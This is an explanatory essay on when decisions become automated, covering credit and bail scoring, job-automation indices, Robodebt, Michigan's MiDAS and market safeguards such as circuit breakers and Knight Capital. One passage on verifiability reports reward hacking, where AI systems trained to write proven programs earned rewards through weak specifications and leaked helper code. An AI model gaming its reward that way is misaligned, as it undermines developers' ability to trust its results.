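A misplaced ad costs a fraction of a cent, so advertising can't show whether stakes or feedback mattered more. It does show one way low stakes produce feedback. To find out whether people like an unfamiliar ad, a system can show it to them. If 1,000 trial showings get a click rate of 1% instead of 2%, and each click is worth 50 cents, the experiment costs $5. A lender could also experiment by approving 1,000 applicants it would normally refuse. If 15% default and each default costs $4,000, the lender loses $600,000, minus the interest the others pay.

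### Outcomes nobody sees

Lenders need such experiments because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The decision determines which cases get a recorded result, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Rona-Tas reports that scoring models typically sort 60–80% of borrowers correctly, but this figure covers only people who received loans, while the bank has to judge everyone who applies. Lending to everyone for a while wouldn't fully solve the problem, because different people would apply if they knew there was no screening.

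Bail data has the same gap. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released (15%) miss their court date. If the court had released all 1,000, the rate could have been anywhere from 10.5%, with every detained defendant appearing, to 40.5%, with none appearing.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues found a way to narrow the uncertainty, using New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. With invented numbers, the comparison works like this:

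1. A lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and a stricter judge releases 80 out of a similar 100.
2. The program takes the lenient judge's 90 and picks the ten with the highest predicted risk to detain.
3. That leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the stricter judge released, and the court knows how all of them behaved.
4. If fewer of the program's 80 missed court than the stricter judge's 80, the program chose better.

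This method can test detaining more people than the lenient judge did, but it can't show what would happen if the defendants that judge detained were released. For wider comparisons, the researchers had to make assumptions about the missing outcomes. They estimated that using the program could cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed appearances.

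American courts nevertheless used risk scores only as advice to judges. The Manhattan Bail Project was already using a points scale in 1961 to recommend defendants for release, at about the time department stores began to score shoppers. Courts and stores both had records of outcomes, except for the people they turned down, so feedback doesn't easily explain why only the stores decided by score alone.

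Higher stakes are one plausible reason, since an error can take away a defendant's liberty or expose someone else to a crime. Defendants' right to a hearing is another. Courts also had less to gain from automation than stores did. A court that has to hold the hearing anyway saves little of the judge's time by automating the last few minutes, while a store could do without much of its credit department.

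Advisory scores can still strongly influence decisions. In *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, Gsenger and Strle (2021) cite research on child-welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania who tended to move their own risk estimates towards the model's, although they could disagree with it. If caseworkers follow the score, the feedback also gets worse, because later records no longer show what they would have decided without it.

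Brynjolfsson and Mitchell note that a program that learns by watching people work can combine the experience of a whole team, but may copy the team's mistakes if the team's decisions are its only examples. Training on results that are independent of those decisions removes this limit. For example, a program trained on photographs of skin and the results of the biopsies that followed could diagnose skin cancer more accurately than doctors.

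### Scoring jobs for suitability

It is easy to pick convenient cases when comparing only a handful of industries. Some researchers have instead scored thousands of tasks by how well they suit machine learning. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell proposed eight criteria, including large sets of digital examples, clear feedback and a pattern that doesn't change quickly. They observed that correct answers are hard to obtain in hiring, legal cases and psychiatric diagnosis. But their criteria also include tolerance for error, so a task can score well partly because mistakes matter little.

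Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) applied a longer version in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*. Online workers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements on a five-point scale. Credit authorisers were among the five occupations rated most suitable for machine learning, as the history of lending would suggest, but so were concierges and funeral directors, whose work has no comparable history of automation so far. The researchers warn that the scores cover technical feasibility and leave out law, economics and culture.

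According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the 23 factors had equal weight and lower-stakes tasks counted as more suitable. Moving one factor from the bottom of the scale to the top changes an activity's score by 4/23, or 0.17, about half the typical spread between activities. Because the score includes both feedback and stakes, it can't be used to separate the two.

A newer index, from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), comes closer. It estimates how easily developers could teach a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. An AI model scored 17,951 tasks, giving zero to those that need a physical body and rating the rest on eight properties, including how the result would be verified, how soon feedback comes and whether software can simulate the setting. Stakes are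 not one of the eight, but they may still have had some influence, because the model also took the occupation into account and the paper's example contrasts a secretary's routine letters with a chief executive's high-stakes ones.

On Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, data entry and payroll clerks score near the top, and credit authorisers come eighth of 894 occupations. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators also score above the median, because instruments report the results of their actions at once. Musicians and chief executives score below it. If low-stakes work were automated first, musicians would come well before reactor operators, but the index predicts the reverse. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared their scores with what employers automated.

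*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect feedback to matter. In its model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it, and machines take over once they can do it more cheaply than people. Automated tasks may then grow and produce still more data, while tasks with little data are automated later. Data from one task can also help with similar ones, so automation can spread from well-recorded tasks to those like them. The last tasks take a very long time to automate. Whether a task is automated depends on productivity and on the prices of labour and capital, and the harm from a mistake has no separate role.

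Employment records are only an indirect check. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separates work that produces a first version of something from work that judges whether it is correct. White-collar occupations with more of the first kind of work grew more slowly in every period since 2012. The gap did not suddenly widen after 2022, when generative AI became popular, and most of it disappears when Gan compares occupations within the same broad family. A first version can also be hard to check, so these figures don't show whether easy-to-check tasks were automated sooner.

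### Does AI master whatever people can verify?

In 2025 two AI researchers proposed stronger versions of the feedback hypothesis. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The most suitable tasks are those where everyone agrees on the right answer, attempts can be checked in seconds and many at a time, the checks reliably reflect quality, and better attempts can be ranked above worse ones. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, whereas a new diet takes years to test even though proposing one is quick. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or software tests.

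Andrej Karpathy contrasted older software, which automated what programmers could specify, with a newer kind that "easily automates what you can verify" (quoted in *The verifiability gradient*). On this view, AI practises a task, so it needs an environment where it can start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the proposed benchmarks, and that most were easy to verify. But Wei also says that it is hard for benchmarks to become popular if they are hard to verify. The sample therefore contains few tasks that are supposed to be difficult for AI. It is easier to test Wei's prediction that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

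One objection is that a checker tests what somebody wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. If a program has to sort a list and the test checks only whether the output is in order, an empty list passes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports this problem in training AI to write programs with machine-checked proofs. Weak specifications and leaked helper code let the system earn rewards easily. After the researchers filtered out such tasks, it ended with a reward of only 9.7% on problems held back for testing. Better checks made the training signal more accurate but also scarcer, because fewer attempts succeeded.

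*The Novelty Bottleneck* adds that people can know whether an answer is right without knowing what to ask for. In its model, a 100-hour project that is one-fifth novel needs about 20 hours of human thought. If perfect checking lets the AI correct half of its own mistakes on the novel part, people must still supply ten hours.

Wei and Karpathy also write only about what programs can do. A program can do a task well without being given the final decision, as bail prediction shows.

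### Separating feedback from low stakes

Feedback and low stakes usually come together, but a few pairs pull them apart:

| Pair | Stakes | Feedback | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card loans and university places | Serious for the applicant in both | Repayment for loans, no agreed measure for students | Scores for loans, people for places |
| Ad placement and card fraud | Tiny for ads, moderate for fraud | Plentiful in both | Mostly machines in both |
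| Shop credit and bail | Much higher for bail | Recorded in both, with gaps for those refused | Scores for credit, judges for bail |

The first two pairs fit the feedback explanation better and the third fits the stakes explanation better, but the decisions in each pair also differ in other ways. Universities admit students once a year, while card issuers receive applications daily, so volume could explain the first pair. Law and labour savings could explain the third.

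The pairs suggest that feedback mostly limited what machine learning could do well, while stakes, law and cost influenced whether anyone let it act. The two influences also overlap, because an organisation can reasonably collect feedback by trial and error only where errors do little harm. Where trials are dangerous, it needs records of past human decisions or a good simulator. Reactor operators train on simulators, which partly explains why their work scores so high on the 2026 index.

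## Government decisions: audits, inquiries and court records

American judges kept the final say on bail, but other public bodies let computers decide cases alone. The people affected usually can't go elsewhere, and public bodies rarely go bankrupt over mistakes, so their own loss per error (L in the cost-benefit model) can be small.

### From arithmetic to accusations

Governments generally began with sums and moved towards judgements about individuals:

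| Decision | When computers took it over | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| How much to pay a pensioner or employee | 1950s, United States and Britain | Ruled on entitlement |
| Whether a tax return adds up, and which returns to audit | 1960s, United States | Carried out the audits |
| Whether a student gets a grant, and how much | 1980s, Netherlands | Considered objections |
| Whether a driver owes a speeding fine | 1990, Netherlands | Entered camera data, considered appeals |
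| Whether a benefit claimant owes money or committed fraud | 2013, Michigan; 2015, Australia | Considered some cases and appeals |

The stakes rise roughly from the top of the table to the bottom, as the stakes-first principle predicts. But the later decisions are also harder to reduce to rules, and the dates come from different countries. The two Dutch rows make a fairer comparison, and they go against the principle. Computers decided grants before speeding fines, even though a fine is usually much smaller than a year's grant and a photograph of a speeding car is easier to check than a family's finances.

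*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the automation of government decisions through three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge each case and computers at most keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer assesses the case and officials mostly work through its forms. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer complaints.

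Dutch grant officials once decided which students were gifted enough and poor enough to deserve a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. From the mid-1960s, computers stored the records and printed the decisions. Each automated step required the steps before it to be standardized, which left officials less to decide. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law confirmed the change, and from then on a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

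Traffic fines took longer to automate because speeding came under criminal law, which required an individual judgement. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences to administrative law, with fixed fines. Cameras recorded speeding cars, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computer issued the fines. The legal procedure had been a bigger obstacle to automation than the harm a wrong fine might do.

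Bovens and Zouridis list several conditions that favour this kind of automation: the law has an if/then structure, the agency is centralised and handles many similar cases, and managers who want efficiency support the lawyers and system designers. They do not list the harm from a wrong decision. But they chose two cases to illustrate a pattern and did not test these conditions against agencies that kept their officials.

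### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the decision that someone on benefits owed money back. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. The system divided the yearly figure by 26 to get a fortnightly average. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), if the average was higher than the reported income, the department invited the person to show that they had reported correctly. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

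Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | While employed (13 fortnights) | While on benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
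| Benefit paid per fortnight | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None | A$150 |

The system calculates that the person was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when the true debt is zero. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Information Age gives a higher figure of 526,000 people who received debt notices. The government withdrew the debts and promised to refund about A$751 million it had already collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

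In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry found that the cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, although government lawyers had advised that using it this way was unlawful. Tribunals had also repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

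The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people the inquiry had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being drafted, and that a second had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

### Michigan's fraud system

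MiDAS, which Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013, went further than Robodebt because it decided whether people had been dishonest. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how a case could pass through it without a person:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's wage records.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
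3. If the claimant did not reply in time, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also stated that they had not meant to mislead.
4. It demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had their tax refunds seized. The agency could then take part of their wages.

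MiDAS could not determine what a claimant had intended. In one case, more than a year after the agency had posted a questionnaire online, MiDAS treated a woman's failure to answer it as proof of fraud. She had stopped claiming benefits and admitted deleting the agency's emails. Her bill was $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty.

The share of wrong findings depends on which cases are counted:

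| Cases | Share of fraud findings reversed or not upheld |
|---|---|
| Some of the computer-decided cases, in a 2016 review | 93% |
| Cases that went to appeal, in a 2016 state audit | 92% |
| 40,195 computer-decided cases without an appeal, in the full 2017 review | 85% |
| 22,589 cases without an appeal that the computer passed to an investigator, in the same review | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the appeals figure from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) is the best source because it covers every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that had not gone to appeal. About 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, were overturned. In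 most of these, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than at determining whether they were fraudulent.

The computer may have sent investigators stronger cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much they helped. The investigators still got nearly half of their cases wrong. Staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the computer, so involving a person did not necessarily add any judgement.

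It is sometimes unclear whether a person or a computer decided a case. An agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings in one woman's case, but the computer log marked the steps as automatic and showed them happening within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The state later began refunding more than $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could sue the state for damages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state then settled with about 3,000 of them for $20 million. That is about $6,700 each before legal costs. In a separate case, *Cahoo v.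 SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

### Dutch childcare benefits

Officials did most of the harm in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, though a computer helped choose whom to investigate. The tax authority paid parents in advance, largely automatically, and settled the accounts later. From 2013 a statistical model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials did not learn why the model had picked a case.

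Other families came under suspicion because officials investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Officials stopped payments, demanded years of paperwork and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall. For example, if childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 75%, the parents receive €9,000 and should pay the other €3,000 themselves. If they can prove they paid only €2,500, a proportional correction would base the benefit on €11,500 of proven costs and reclaim €375. Under the all-or-nothing approach, officials reclaimed the full €9,000, which is 24 times as much.

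The highest administrative court upheld that approach until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents were affected.

This case is weak evidence about full automation because people decided to reclaim the money. But it shows that using a model only to select cases can be dangerous if suspicion has serious consequences. A family that loses its benefit during an investigation is harmed even if the official later clears them.

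### Savings and who did the checking

All three governments wanted to recover money. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw that quotes the inquiry's report at length. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and a state audit found that it had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. Dutch politicians demanded tougher action after a widely publicised benefit fraud in 2013.

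Volume mattered too. Australian officials had been investigating about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The agency handled the increase by making recipients do the checking, and some of them needed payslips from as far back as 2010. Michigan did the same with its questionnaires. Shifting the work to claimants lowers F in the cost-benefit model, because the agency doesn't pay for their time.

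Written rules explain some of what happened. In both Australia and Michigan, the agency automated a question it had the data to answer instead of the one the law required it to answer. Australian law had a clear rule, to assess people on their income in each fortnight, but the agency could not apply it using the tax data. Michigan law required a judgement about intent, which no logic tree could make.

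Michigan's consultants had proposed that an examiner review each decision the computer recommended, but the agency did not adopt this. The same consultants wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. For an agency that wanted more fraud findings, removing lenient officials was a benefit of automation separate from any saving in wages.

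The agencies could go ahead because claimants bore most of the losses at first. Robodebt eventually cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (The New Daily, 2026), more than the whole package was supposed to save. But much of that cost came years later, under a different government. A budget official in 2015 who counted only the losses expected in the next few years would still have approved the scheme.

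### Debts that can be cancelled

A decision to collect a benefit debt seems reversible, because the agency can cancel the debt and return the money with interest. In Michigan, one man received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014, and the agency took his tax refund the following June. By the end of September it had declared its finding void, and it later returned what it had taken.

Others could not get back what they had lost. Carr reports that people accused through MiDAS lost homes and cars, went bankrupt, and kept failing credit checks after the agency corrected its records. Robodebt recipients took out loans and drained their pension savings to pay debts they did not owe. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

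A decision can therefore be reversible for the agency but not for the person it affects. The agency can cancel a debt by changing a database, but even a short loss of income can cause someone with no savings further losses that the agency never records. Under a rule to automate reversible decisions first, agencies could have approved all of these systems if they judged reversibility by their own records.

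### Systems without a scandal

Most automated government decisions attract no inquiry. Since 2008, Norwegian employees have received a completed tax return, which they can accept by doing nothing. As in Michigan, a decision takes effect if the person doesn't respond, but in Norway this only means that the figures from employers and banks stand. Yearly income is also the right basis for a yearly tax, whereas Robodebt used a yearly income figure to judge a single fortnight.

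Automation can also improve on officials' decisions. A Dutch department head once refused a student a grant because the student had arrived by car, which a computer would not do. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors came from systems that gave incomplete support, because officials relied on them too much. Partial automation may therefore be worse than either a careful official or a complete system, which weakens the case for always keeping a person involved in agencies' decisions.

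Still, the absence of a scandal is poor evidence that a system is accurate. A driver may pay a wrong €50 fine because contesting it would take an afternoon, and the agency will record a successful collection. Routine systems can also apply one mistake to everyone. Dutch designers had to turn the rules on students' travel expenses into code, and a court later rejected their interpretation. The new fines system could not consider a missing road sign because the law no longer allowed it.

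### What inquiries can establish

Inquiries provide unusually good evidence of motives because they can obtain private documents and question officials under oath. The Robodebt inquiry received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Testimony can also reveal ignored warnings, which company reports almost never do. In Michigan, a former agency director testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

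An inquiry's conclusions depend on the evidence it obtains. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law. Officials had withheld the instructions given to lawyers for their 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had considered essentially the same scheme. Six years later, the royal commission had that evidence and reached the opposite conclusion.

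Court records have different limits. When the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan decided whether the MiDAS case could go to trial, it had to interpret disputed evidence in favour of whichever side opposed judgment without a trial. Its account of who ignored which warning is therefore not a final finding of fact, and settlements leave such disputes unresolved.

As with the Patriot inquiries, these records don't show how typical the failures were, because nobody keeps a full count of the systems that worked. To estimate this fairly, auditors would have to pick automated systems at random and recheck a sample of decisions from each, including uncontested ones. Michigan's 2017 review came close for one system, but the agency carried it out only after the scandal forced it to.

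### Fully automated decisions in 2025 and 2026

Computers still issue tax assessments and traffic fines without an official considering each case. German law has allowed fully automatic tax assessments since 2017, and Britain loosened its general limits on solely automated decisions in 2025. But some governments have limited automated accusations. Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and Australia no longer bases debt claims on averaged income alone. These systems use fixed rules or statistical scores, not generative AI.

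The cost of the earlier failures is still rising. In June 2026 an Australian court approved a further Robodebt settlement of A$548.5 million, the country's largest from a class action, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due to share the compensation.

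A newer Australian system penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 people. Parliament had given officials discretion over these cancellations from April 2022, but the software kept applying the old rule for more than two years.

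## Did safeguards come before or after failures?

In the Australian jobseeker case, the law included a safeguard that had not been built into the software. This timing matters to the stakes-first principle because people often justify automating a dangerous decision by pointing to the safeguards around it. A safeguard added only after a failure did not lower the stakes when the decision was first automated.

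| System | In use | Earlier safeguard | Failure | New rule or limit | Years from failure to new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic order delivery, New York | 1976 | Cap on order size, 1976 | Crash, October 1987 | Market-wide halts, October 1988 | 1.0 |
| Trading algorithms, US exchanges | Late 1990s | Market-wide halts, 1988 | Flash crash, May 2010 | Single-stock pauses, June 2010; price bands, April 2013 | 0.1; 2.9 |
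| Knight Capital's order router | By 2003 | Market Access Rule, July 2011 | August 2012 | Testing rules for exchanges, November 2014 | 2.3 |
| Patriot | 1984 | Ban on automatic mode, 1984 | Shootdowns, 2003 | Permission needed to fire, 2003 | Under 1 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Appeal to a tribunal | Unlawful debts from 2015 | Averaging dropped, 2019 | About 4 |
| Waymo's freeway rides, California | November 2025 | Driverless permits, 2018 | Closed lanes entered, May 2026 | Freeway ban, November 2026 | 0.5 |
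| Automated judgements of people, France | Unclear | Law of January 1978 | None before the law | – | Rule came first |

Every system that failed already had some safeguard, but usually against a different danger from the one that caused the failure. For example, New York's cap limited the size of a single order, while the trouble in 1987 came from thousands of orders arriving together.

### The 1987 crash and market-wide halts

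On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage drop. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of using a computer model to decide when to sell index futures as prices fell. In a made-up example, a fund with $1 billion in shares might sell $50 million of futures for every 2% fall. This protects a single fund, but if 60 such funds follow the same rule, a 2% fall leads to $3 billion of sales, which push prices down further and trigger more sales.

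Index arbitrage then spread the fall in prices from futures to shares, through an electronic order system that couldn't keep up. The next day the exchange asked its members to stop using the system for program trades.

It is unclear how much of the crash was a failure of automation. Models calculated how much to sell, but people usually placed the orders, and prices also fell steeply in countries with hardly any program trading. The crash is better evidence of how quickly regulators and exchanges responded.

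A presidential task force recommended circuit breakers in January 1988, and the exchanges introduced them that October. A circuit breaker halts trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount from the previous day's close. The halt gives people time to find buyers and check whether other traders can pay. At first, a 250-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall stopped it for two hours.

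The exchanges had set the thresholds in points, so as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall could trigger a halt. By October 1997 the thresholds were 350 and 550 points, and a fall of about 7% closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year, with the first halt at 10%.

### The 2010 flash crash and price bands

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of index futures. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken the company more than five hours.

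The futures exchange already had a safeguard for this situation. Its computers paused trading for five seconds when further orders threatened to move the price too far, and futures prices began to recover after the pause. The stock exchanges had no shared pause for individual shares. The New York exchange slowed its own automatic trading in many stocks, but orders could go to other exchanges, where some shares briefly traded for a penny.

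The market-wide halt never took effect. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest, short of the 10% threshold, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading anyway. The Dow recovered most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those just before the fall. A sale at half the earlier price stood. Trades were therefore reversible only when the price error was extreme, and investors learned the threshold after they had traded.

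In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. The bad trade that set off the pause still went through. Price bands, which the exchanges began to introduce in April 2013, block such trades. If a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, a 5% band prevents trades below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $38 for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

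Price bands can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening and the bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which made those funds harder to price.

### Knight Capital

The SEC had proposed another safeguard in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to have a program that checks each order before it reaches an exchange and blocks it if the price or size looks wrong, if it seems to be a duplicate, or if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, with an extension to November for some requirements.

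Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in American shares. Its router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code in the router.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
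3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server. Power Peg started up and kept sending orders, because it could no longer tell when to stop.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions. It traded 397 million shares, was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million. The average execution was for about 100 shares, which was within New York's 1976 cap.

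Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At the average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, so an automatic stop could have kept the loss small.

Knight's staff had chances to intervene. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on the emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

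Knight had also introduced the code a few servers at a time over several days. This precaution revealed nothing, because the New York exchange did not start the program that used the new code until 1 August.

The rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight's system failed. The firm's compliance department had concluded that Knight satisfied it, but its review mostly listed existing controls and did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

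The SEC did not bring its first case under the rule until October 2013, when Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings, according to the SEC's announcement (2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that stock exchanges had brought smaller cases earlier. The law firm also sees Knight's failings reflected in Regulation SCI, a set of testing and monitoring rules that the SEC proposed in March 2013 and adopted in November 2014. But Regulation SCI mainly covers exchanges and large trading platforms, and the proposal left out many brokers.

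In the cost-benefit model, organisations skimp on safeguards when other people bear the losses. Knight bore most of this loss itself, and the penalty was less than 3% of it. The firm more likely underestimated the chance of such an error than decided that the loss was acceptable.

### Missing, unconnected and ignored safeguards

In 2010 the stock exchanges had no common price limit for individual shares, and a new rule could supply one. Knight, however, had failed to connect a limit that the law already required. Another law requiring the same limit would have added little unless someone tested whether the limit actually blocked orders that exceeded it.

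It is only partly fair to call the 97 emails ignored warnings, as people sometimes do. Staff didn't expect to read them, so they were hardly a safeguard. Robodebt is a clearer case of an ignored safeguard, because officials continued the scheme after tribunals had ruled against its method. After the first Patriot shootdown, commanders added a safeguard, but it failed because of a misunderstood order.

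These differences affect what the table can show. A rule made soon after a failure may address a problem that nobody had, even though the short gap looks like a quick response. A long gap may matter less if regulators began to enforce an adequate rule that already existed.

### Driverless cars

California required permits before companies could run cars without a driver, but the first tests on its roads came before any such law. *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Pritchard, 2014) reports that Google had driven more than 100,000 miles there with a safety driver by early 2011. Google then asked for regulation because it worried that if lawmakers waited for a bad accident, their reaction could set the technology back by years. The company therefore had a commercial reason to want rules early, and it helped shape them.

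California passed its autonomous vehicle law in September 2012, and its rules for testing with a driver took effect two years later. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones* dates the first draft of the rules for testing without one to December 2015 and the first applications to April 2018. Waymo, which began as Google's project, received the first driverless testing permit that October. Here the safeguard preceded full autonomy by about six months.

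Permits can also limit where, when and how fast a car drives itself. In November 2026, California allowed Mercedes-Benz's system only on certain freeways, by day, at up to 40 miles an hour, and Nuro's cars in two counties at up to 35, according to the California DMV's permit list.

Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). It must also submit a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The mileage alone proves little because injury crashes are rare. Human drivers have about 3.8 per million miles by Waymo's benchmark, so a car would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence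 that it does better.

Waymo's safety data covers 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that comparable human drivers would have had. The human figure includes an adjustment for injury crashes never reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% in its own analysis of 2021–2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

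California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides in every city, for the second time that year.

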